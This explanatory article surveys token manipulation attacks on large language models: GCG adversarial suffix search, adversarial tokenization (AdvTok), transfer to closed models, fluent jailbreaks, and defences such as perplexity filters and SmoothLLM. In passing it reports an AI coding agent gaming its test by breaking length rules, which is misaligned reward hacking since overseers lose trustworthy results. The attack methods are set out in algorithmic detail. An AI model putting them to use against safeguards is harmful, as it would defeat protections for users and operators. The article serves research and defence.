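# Token manipulation attacks on large language models and the legal norms proposed to counter them

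## How text becomes tokens, and where a model's safeguards sit

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, one piece at a time, what comes next. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model computes only with these numbers. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte.

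Token manipulation attacks exploit the conversion of text into tokens. The attacker changes which tokens reach the model so that a safeguard misses something the model can still interpret, or so that the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction from its operator. Engineers have responded by fixing flaws in tokenizers, filters and training, and by proposing to sign or encrypt prompts. Legal responses include hacking offences, duties on developers and court sanctions. Both the technical and the legal responses depend on what text the model receives and where that text is checked.

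### From text to token identifiers

A tokenizer uses a vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens, each with its own number, called the token identifier. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, define a tokenization of a text as any sequence of tokens from the vocabulary that spells out the text when joined end to end. The model represents each identifier as a vector, a long list of numbers. Yeung (2026) explains in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* that training gives words of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions.

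Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way of compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation systems then had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words and had to look up the rest in a dictionary. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each join becomes a merge rule, and the tokenizer later applies the rules in the order it learned them.

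Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of each word. The letter r stands before the dot twice, so the procedure joins them into "r·". It then joins l and o into "lo", "lo" and w into "low", and e and "r·" into "er·". (Each of these pairs occurs twice, and other pairs tie with them; in a real body of text the counts settle the order.) The vocabulary now holds the eleven symbols it started with plus four new ones. Given the word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, the tokenizer applies its four rules in turn:

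l o w e r · → l o w e r· → lo w e r· → low e r· → low er·

The tokenizer splits the unseen word into two familiar pieces. Current tokenizers do the same with far larger vocabularies. Many fall back on single bytes for rare characters, so one unusual symbol may become three or four tokens.

The merge rules produce one split for each text, called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary allows many others. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, splits "penguin" into p+enguin, but its vocabulary also allows peng+uin. The word's seven letters have six gaps, each of which can be cut or not, so there are at most 2^6, or 64, splits. A real vocabulary permits only some of these, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh and colleagues found that models trained on the canonical split can still interpret others, which is why an alternative split can serve as an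 attack. Different identifiers can also stand for the same text. In the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, for example, 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. Two inputs can therefore look identical on a screen but differ in every number the model receives.

### One sequence for everyone

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*. The model receives it in this form even though the application appears to separate the company that set it up, the person typing, the model and any search tool. A chat template takes the list of messages, each labelled with a role, and joins them with control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure.

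In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, for example, control token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates its header from its content, and 200007 closes it. The model reads a conversation with one question as a single line. The line begins with three complete messages, whose headers are the words "system", "developer" and "user". They contain, respectively, general settings such as the date, the operator's instructions, and the question. The line ends with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Without those last two items, it might continue the user's question instead of answering it. If the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, the result goes into the same line as another message.

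Templates differ between models, even between models built on the same base. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 each have their own markers, and Gemma 2's template has no system role, according to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). Names also differ. Most of the field calls the operator's standing instructions the system message, but in OpenAI's format they are the developer message.

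OpenAI ranks roles by authority, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so text from a web search should never outrank the user who asked for it. Models learn this ranking through training, but nothing in their architecture prevents them from obeying the lowest-ranked text. An attacker who forges a control token, or a good imitation of one, can also make text appear to come from a higher role.

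### Safeguards along the path

Developers place checks before the model, inside it and after it, a strategy known as defence in depth.

| Safeguard | Position | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Before the model | Characters |
| Guard classifier | Before the model, after it, or both | Tokens from its own tokenizer |
| System message | Inside the sequence | Nothing by itself; the model reads it along with everything else |
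| Refusal training | In the model's weights | Tokens from the model's tokenizer |
| Output filter | After the model | The finished answer, usually as text |

A text filter checks for suspicious patterns or cleans up the input. The one in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) strips stray characters, makes capitalization consistent and corrects obvious typing errors. A guard classifier is a separate model, usually smaller, that labels a text safe or unsafe; Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example. Operators can chain these checks in order of how much computation they need. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) proposes a system in which a pattern filter takes under a millisecond, a small classifier checks what remains, and a larger one checks only the doubtful cases. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on.

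Refusal training changes the model itself by pushing it towards answers that human raters score highly. In adversarial training, developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them, a practice that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds almost universal among leading models. The system message adds instructions at the time of use. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), it instructs the model to treat everything between two delimiters as data. The same model then rereads its answer in a fresh context and withholds it if it finds harm. An earlier version of that defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, but the classifier missed 116 of 300 harmful test requests.

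As the table's last column shows, these safeguards share a weakness. Each checks one representation of the input, so an attacker looks for another that gets past the safeguard and that the model still follows. A filter that searches for a forbidden word misses an unfamiliar spelling of it. A guard classifier may split a word into harmless-looking fragments, while the model behind it uses a different tokenizer and recovers the meaning. Yeung therefore advises operators to inspect both the raw text and the tokens.

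Stacking the checks, known as "defence in depth", helps to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs, but it is unclear whether it closes the gap. In the study of chained classifiers, two models shared only 23% of their errors, though that figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, and attackers adapt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports attacks on a stack of seven safeguards. The same requests tended to get past several of them, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. On shared inputs, four of the seven returned the unprotected model's own answer to nearly every attack prompt. The paper advises testing the assembled stack, because separate tests of each layer do not reliably show how the layers perform together.

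Attacks on complete models also often succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, compiled developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell over the period, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The February 2026 edition still reported a high success rate.

### Four kinds of attacker

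The most familiar kind of attacker types text into a chat window or sends it through a text-only programming interface. This attacker directly controls only the characters, which the tokenizer then splits into tokens, but can influence the split with odd spellings, invisible characters and strings of apparent gibberish.

Another attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for somebody's assistant to read it. The victim's own software then adds the text to the sequence, often as a tool result, so the attacker never contacts the model.

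Someone who can submit token identifiers, or who has the model's weights on their own computer, can choose any split and insert any control token. With the weights, they can also calculate how each change shifts the answer. Providers of hosted models can block the submission of token identifiers by accepting only text, as Geh and colleagues point out, but customers who need token-level access for legitimate work would lose it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't be restricted this way, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are less than a year behind the best closed models.

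The remaining attacker alters the files that hold the vocabulary, merge rules, chat template or training data. The victim then runs a compromised model, and inspecting the prompt will not reveal the tampering.

Attacks at these positions require very different levels of skill. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) sorted fifty attacks from the literature by difficulty. They rated splitting up banned words to get past a filter as low, planting instructions in outside sources as medium, and both token-level jailbreaks and supply chain attacks as high. These ratings reflect the difficulty of inventing an attack better than the difficulty of repeating one, since a published string or script only has to be copied.

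### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and some confusing words

In a jailbreak, a user who is entitled to use the model breaks the provider's rules by getting it to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. In prompt injection, the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads for someone other than the attacker, and that person is then usually the victim. The same token manipulation can be used in either attack, but the injured party differs, and the applicable law may differ too.

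Authors do not keep to this usage. Bengio and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any input designed to get around safeguards, so their figure of one half includes many inputs that others would call jailbreaks. Geh and colleagues use the term for attacks in which someone intercepts a harmless request and appends something to it.

In earlier research on language processing, "token manipulation" meant swapping, deleting or reordering words and characters to cause a program to make errors, and Zahid and colleagues still define it roughly that way. In computer security, a token is often a credential, a string that proves a program may use an account. Such a credential is always called an "access token" here.

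### Measuring success

Most attack studies report an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge deems successful. They argue that two such rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and the judges measure it properly. A medical trial would be unconvincing if it compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, but attack studies regularly make similar comparisons.

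Allowing more attempts can inflate an attack's reported success rate, because many studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt and reaches about 60% in 90 attempts without any improvement in the attack itself.

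The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models, including the now very old Llama 2. One method, which translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong, scored 96.0% with a judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% with one that checked whether the answer was useful. Of the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

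The stricter judge followed the criteria of StrongREJECT, a test that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It consists of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring rule. A judging model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

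(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does an answer that agrees to help and then says nothing useful. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. Against human ratings of 1,361 answers, the search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1; StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Souly and colleagues also found a reason why empty answers are so common, at least in the models of that time: jailbreaks that defeat a model's safety training tend to make it less capable as well.

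*JailMeter* (2026) argues that the clutter jailbreaks leave in an answer distorts StrongREJECT's scores, and reports 97.27% accuracy for its own method on its own benchmark. But Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judging methods on that benchmark, using the same underlying model for every method that needed one, and JailMeter ranked below StrongREJECT. JADES, a newer method that breaks each request into sub-questions, came first with 95.2%, and StrongREJECT came second with 93.0%.

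A StrongREJECT average differs from a success rate, although the two are written the same way. An average of 0.25 can come from one complete answer and three refusals, or from four answers too vague to help anyone.

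## Searching for token strings that make a model comply

An attacker who has a model's weights can search for a jailbreak with a program that adds a short string of tokens to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to comply. The finished string, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and code. Hardly anyone would type such a string by accident, so it may be evidence of intent. Most of these searches derive from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

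### How the search works

The program needs a score to compare strings. GCG scores a string by how likely it makes the model to begin its answer by agreeing and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to...". The model predicts each token from those before it, so after such an opening it will probably continue with the answer. GCG doesn't score one particular harmful answer in full, because a request has many possible answers and a string tuned to one of them would be of little use for other requests. The word "Sure" alone would be a poor target, because a string containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce it.

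Write x for the request plus the string, and y₁ to y_H for the tokens of the desired opening. The program tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. If the opening had two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the loss would be about 0.92.

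Tokens can't change gradually, so the program has to swap one for another. With a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps, too many to test in every round. GCG narrows them down:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token stood there.
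2. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to find the true loss. The gradient is a straight-line estimate, and a swap is a large jump, so the estimate can be badly wrong.
4. It keeps the string with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds, or 256,000 tests for one string. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose a single position in each round and tested swaps only there. With the same number of tests per round, GCG made the open model Vicuna reproduce 88 of 100 harmful texts word for word, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded with 57 texts and AutoPrompt with 3.

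A single string can also work for many requests. To find one, the program adds up the losses over several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the string succeeds on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues tuned strings on 25 requests and tested them on 100 new ones, where they succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

The search handles token identifiers, but most attackers can send only text. When the tokenizer splits the finished string, it may produce different tokens from the ones that the program tested. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, therefore convert every candidate to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change. (Someone who can submit identifiers directly has no such problem.)

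### Transfer to closed models in 2023

The makers of closed models do not release the weights, so an attacker cannot compute gradients on them. Zou and colleagues tuned strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and sent them to closed models with 388 new requests. The results, now history, surprised them:

| Model | Request alone | Best single short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
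| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker had up to four tries per request. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers to each prompt, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

It is still not clear why the strings transferred. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna resembled OpenAI's models because its training data came from ChatGPT. That may explain part of the result but probably not all of it, because in a further comparison, strings tuned on Llama models with extra training on Claude's outputs did best on average across a set of closed models. Zou and colleagues also found that transfer improved during the first half of the 500 search rounds and then declined, which suggests that the later rounds fitted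 the string to peculiarities of the open models. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a string can work on other models and requests even when it is tuned on only one of each.

### Where the string stands

GCG places the string after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran one search with the string at the end of the prompt and another with it at the front, using 100 requests on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters. The better position depended on the model, with the front ahead on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) and the end ahead on Mistral (94% against 71%).

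They then moved each finished string to the opposite end of the prompt and counted a success if either position worked. This gives the attacker two tries, but in some cases the success rate rose by more than a second try would explain. Strings tuned on Llama 2 as suffixes succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when either position counted. At least 49% of the requests therefore succeeded with the string at the front, about twice the share that succeeded with it at the end, where it had been tuned. Safety testing with suffixes alone can therefore miss much of the risk.

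Hofer and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Using 30 tokens in total, all found by search, their attack succeeded about 14% of the time when they split the tokens between the two sides of the attacker's instruction, 8% when they put them all before it, and 3% when they put them all after it.

### Better searches

GCG carries only one string from round to round, so a poor early choice can waste the rest of the search. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same 500 rounds to run ten searches of 30 rounds each, then continued the best four for another 50 rounds each. When choosing among strings, they gave extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, because a string can have a good average while doing badly on hard requests. Success on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. *TAO-Attack* (2026) instead changes how token swaps are shortlisted.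 GCG's score combines a swap's direction with its size, so a large step in a poor direction can rank highly. *TAO-Attack* gives priority to direction.

The gradient may matter less to GCG than the method's name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones but kept the testing, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% with gradients. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), random strings used without any testing did substantially worse than strings from a search. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that most of the benefit comes from testing many candidates. If so, an attacker would need only the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, not its full weights.

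AI agents can now write the search programs. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 published methods and let them write, test and revise new ones within a fixed computing budget. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI. The strings had to make it skip its reasoning and label a dangerous request as safe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method.

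The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. The best new methods made it print a word of the attacker's choosing in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on smaller, unrelated models, with random tokens as the target output. Only the search methods carried over to Meta-SecAlign, not the strings. Each attack still needed the target model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about closed models. Most of the new methods recombined known techniques, and late in one run the agent began to game the test, for instance by making the string longer than the rules allowed.

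### Transfer to newer models

In the most direct recent test, the strings largely failed to transfer to leading closed models. Hofer and colleagues tuned strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. They chose 20 pairs of user task and attack on which the strings had already worked against Qwen3-4B, which should favour the attacker.

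| Target | String tuned to one task | String tuned to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on models in the Qwen family, even far larger ones, but lost nearly all of it on other models. However, *Snare* (2026) reports that transfer drops sharply even between a model and a copy of it that has been given a small amount of extra training.

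How well strings transfer between two models also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings from Llama 3.2, the better-aligned model in its comparison, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings worked on Llama. Consistent with this, Eddoubi and colleagues found that strings from the other four models succeeded on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2, while strings from Llama 2 did better on Vicuna than those from DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 or Mistral. If closed models resist harmful requests better than the open models on which attackers can run searches, this asymmetry makes closed models harder to attack.

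Xiao and colleagues report much higher transfer: strings found using Llama 2 had success rates of up to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They tested jailbreaks, which may be easier than making an agent carry out a particular action. Their prompts also told the model in plain words how to begin its answer, and the paper gives no success rate for that instruction without the string. How much the searched tokens contributed is therefore unclear, so the result is weak evidence that strings still transfer to recent closed models.

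### Filtering out improbable text

Gibberish is easy to recognise statistically. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose four tokens of ordinary text have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, for a perplexity of about 3,162. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 passes the first text and blocks the second. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings exceeded that threshold.

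A perplexity filter can miss a short string in a long prompt. If 20 tokens of this gibberish follow 180 tokens of the ordinary text, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 6.3. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches separately, and Pratap and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. Some harmless text also has high perplexity, so Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by adding a small classifier that considers prompt length as well as perplexity.

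### Breaking the string with random edits

A searched string is fragile because the program tuned an exact sequence of tokens, and changing a single character can make the tokenizer split the surrounding text differently. SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and goes with the majority outcome. Pratap and colleagues report that in SmoothLLM's published tests, changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%.

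Let α be the probability that the edits to one copy break the attack. The chance that the defence succeeds is then

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.1, it succeeds only 0.2% of the time. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so it helps only if the edits usually break the attack.

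Erase-and-Check removes the string instead. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If it deletes at least as many tokens as the string contains, one of these versions is the request alone, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches that request. This guarantee covers only strings at the end of the prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues put theirs at the front, which requires a different mode that deletes stretches elsewhere in the prompt and checks many more versions.

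These defences also take extra computing time. SmoothLLM with ten copies runs the model ten times for each prompt. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in a survey of jailbreak defences that the extra computation can recur at every step of an agent's work.

### Fluent attacks

All three defences rely on the attack being a strange or separable piece of text. Pratap and colleagues tested attacks that are neither, collecting 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays and invented scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and running them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without any defence, four of the models refused every prompt, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56, an average compliance rate of 13.3% across the six models.

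The perplexity check flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials across five thresholds. The prompts were no less probable than ordinary text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most harmless requests. The average attack success rate against Erase-and-Check was 13.2% at every deletion depth, including a tenth and half of the prompt, because a role-play has no harmful ending to delete.

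With SmoothLLM, the attacks' average success rate rose slightly, to 15.2%. On Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typing errors disrupt the wording that triggers a model's refusals but leave the meaning of the request intact. This is plausible, but the Phi-4 increase was the largest among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the study does not correct its significance tests for the number of comparisons. The firmer finding is that SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection against these prompts.

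People wrote many of these prompts by hand, but programs can produce fluent attacks too. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful prompts. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoDAN succeeded on more than 98% of requests to each of seven older small models, while GCG succeeded on less than 1% for six of them. The comparison probably understates how effective GCG is, since Eddoubi and colleagues reached 91% with it on the same version of Vicuna that *GUARD-SLM* tested.

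In a more careful comparison, Hofer and colleagues used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the program develops the most promising attempts further. TAP needs only the target's responses, not its weights. It succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. Its average success rate against GPT-5 was below 5%, but for 30% of the task pairs, at least one of four attempts to develop an attack succeeded.

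Fluent attacks may also transfer better than token strings. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed simulated conversations against an open-weight OpenAI model, selected the 40 with the highest harm scores, and replayed them unchanged on closed models. The conversations worked less well on two Claude models than on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but even on Claude the averages reached 16.2%. This figure is hard to compare with the transfer rates for GCG because the tasks and judges differ.

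### Attackers who adapt

Pratap and colleagues used publicly available prompts whose writers had not tuned them against any of these defences. An attacker who knows the defence can tune a string to evade it. Against a perplexity filter, for instance, the attacker can add a penalty for improbable tokens to the search's loss and look for a string that both makes the model comply and reads like ordinary text.

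*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. The 12 included four guard classifiers for prompt injection, but not perplexity filters or SmoothLLM. An automated search that rewrote its attacks as readable text got past three of the classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a classifier would have to block many real notes to catch them.

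Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches such as GCG unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. But GCG can still defeat a defence. A gradient-based attack had a 96% success rate against RPO, a defence that adds protective wording to the prompt.

The automated search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An operator could withhold that score, which may slow an attacker down but is unlikely to be enough. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who often had little information about the system or feedback from it. On a subset of the defences and tasks where both could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

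## Splitting the same text into different tokens

In adversarial tokenization, the attacker keeps the wording of a forbidden request and changes only how it is split into tokens, so anyone who reads the prompt as text sees the plain request. Unlike an adversarial suffix, the attack adds no visible text for a filter to find. Geh and colleagues, who introduced the attack, found that models became more likely to answer harmful requests when the split changed.

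### Distance from the canonical split

Geh and colleagues measure how far a split departs from the canonical one by counting the tokens it adds. Formally, this is an edit distance in which inserting a token adds 1 and deleting a token adds nothing. Llama 3's canonical split of "tokenization" is token+ization. The split token+iza+tion keeps the first token and adds two new ones, so its distance is 2. Splitting the word into its twelve letters gives a distance of 12. The distance cannot exceed the number of characters in the text, and most splits of this word lie near the middle of the range.

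Deletions don't count toward the distance because the researchers wanted to sample random splits at a chosen distance, and they know of no efficient way to do so if deletions count. Without counting deletions, they can represent all possible splits in a diagram. Each position in the text is a point, and each token is an arrow from the point where it begins to the point where it ends, so every route from start to finish is a split. They then stack several copies of the diagram. An arrow that matches the canonical split stays on the same level, and any other arrow leads down one level. A route that descends exactly k levels is a split at distance k.

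### Meaning fades gradually

The attack works only if the model still understands the request. To test this, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and drew 128 random splits of each question at each distance from the canonical split. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, and splits close to the canonical one reduced it only slightly.

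The fifteen-question test was small, but *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Both studies mainly used English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and included newer models. Random splits lowered average scores by about 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, 11% on Qwen3 8B and 10% on Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces than in English. An attacker working in another language might therefore get poorer answers, although the model's refusals might weaken too.

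### Why refusals might not carry over

Refusal training uses requests in their canonical split to shift probability from harmful answers to harmless ones. Geh and colleagues argue that this shift is strongest for the canonical split and weakens for splits further from it. Pretraining, the first stage of training, covers so much text that a text's meaning becomes associated with many of its splits. Refusal training uses far less data, perhaps too little for refusal to become associated with many splits as well. A split can then be close enough to the canonical one for the model to understand the request, but far enough away to avoid the refusal.

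The experiment used a request for malware to attack a bank, with 16 random splits at each distance from the canonical split and 32 answers to each split. The StrongREJECT scores tended to be lowest for the canonical split. On Llama 3 they rose with distance and then fell, as one would expect if moving away from the canonical split weakens refusal before it obscures the meaning. On OLMo 2 they seemed to keep rising. The experiment tested only one request, so the shapes of the curves are weak evidence.

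Zheng and colleagues found that models with only pretraining can't reply fluently to a prompt split into characters. One answered a question about a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Fluent replies appear after instruction tuning, a later stage in which the model learns to respond to requests. Instruction tuning also uses canonical splits and much less data than pretraining, yet its effects carry over to other splits. The small amount of data therefore can't fully explain why refusals don't carry over.

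Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat an odd split as if the text contained spelling mistakes. If so, the attack may partly resemble SmoothLLM's random typing errors, which made Phi-4 comply with more role-play jailbreaks, but this is speculative.

### Searching among neighbouring splits

Random draws waste most of their tries, so Geh and colleagues wrote a search program called AdvTok. Like GCG, it looks for an input that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In each round, it examines the splits at distance 2 from the current one, which it treats as neighbours, and moves to the best:

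v ← the split u in Ne(v) with the highest p(r | q, u)

Here v is the current split of the request, Ne(v) is the set of its neighbours, r is the desired opening, and q is any text before the request. The search needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

A chain of neighbours connects any two splits, because a program can break every token into characters and then merge them differently. But the search can still get stuck at a split that is better than all its neighbours and worse than others further away. Starting from the canonical split gave worse results than starting from a random one, so the published results use random starts. To save computing time, the program scored only 128 randomly chosen neighbours in each round, so a full search might do better.

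### Results against other attacks

Geh and colleagues compared AdvTok with GCG, AutoDAN's genetic search, and FFA, which places the request in fixed fictional scenes. They used three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over 32 answers to each request. "Canonical" is the plain request, split into tokens the normal way.

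| Model and test set | Canonical | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA | AdvTok | AdvTok + AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AdvBench | .023 | .073 | .060 | .022 | .275 | .099 |
| Llama 3, Malicious | .176 | .311 | .173 | .159 | .517 | .235 |
| Llama 3, Masterkey | .272 | .258 | .146 | .211 | .451 | .169 |
| Gemma 2, AdvBench | .020 | .170 | .429 | .109 | .150 | .390 |
| Gemma 2, Malicious | .042 | .385 | .336 | .127 | .104 | .406 |
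| Gemma 2, Masterkey | .219 | .291 | .294 | .215 | .290 | .352 |
| OLMo 2, AdvBench | .015 | .044 | .239 | .447 | .214 | .670 |
| OLMo 2, Malicious | .036 | .070 | .281 | .513 | .238 | .697 |
| OLMo 2, Masterkey | .231 | .211 | .360 | .438 | .370 | .612 |

AdvTok outperformed every other method on Llama 3 by a wide margin. On Gemma 2 it scored below both GCG and AutoDAN on all three test sets, though only narrowly on Masterkey. On OLMo 2 it scored below FFA on all three, with .214 against .447 on AdvBench. GCG ran for only 100 rounds, compared with 500 in the study that introduced it, which somewhat favours AdvTok in the comparison.

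AdvTok doesn't change a request's wording, so an attacker can combine it with attacks that do. On OLMo 2, placing the re-split request inside AutoDAN's text raised the AdvBench score to .670, more than the sum of the two attacks' separate scores. But on Llama 3, every combination did worse than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's training included known jailbreaks, deliberately or not. If so, familiar jailbreak wording may itself trigger a refusal.

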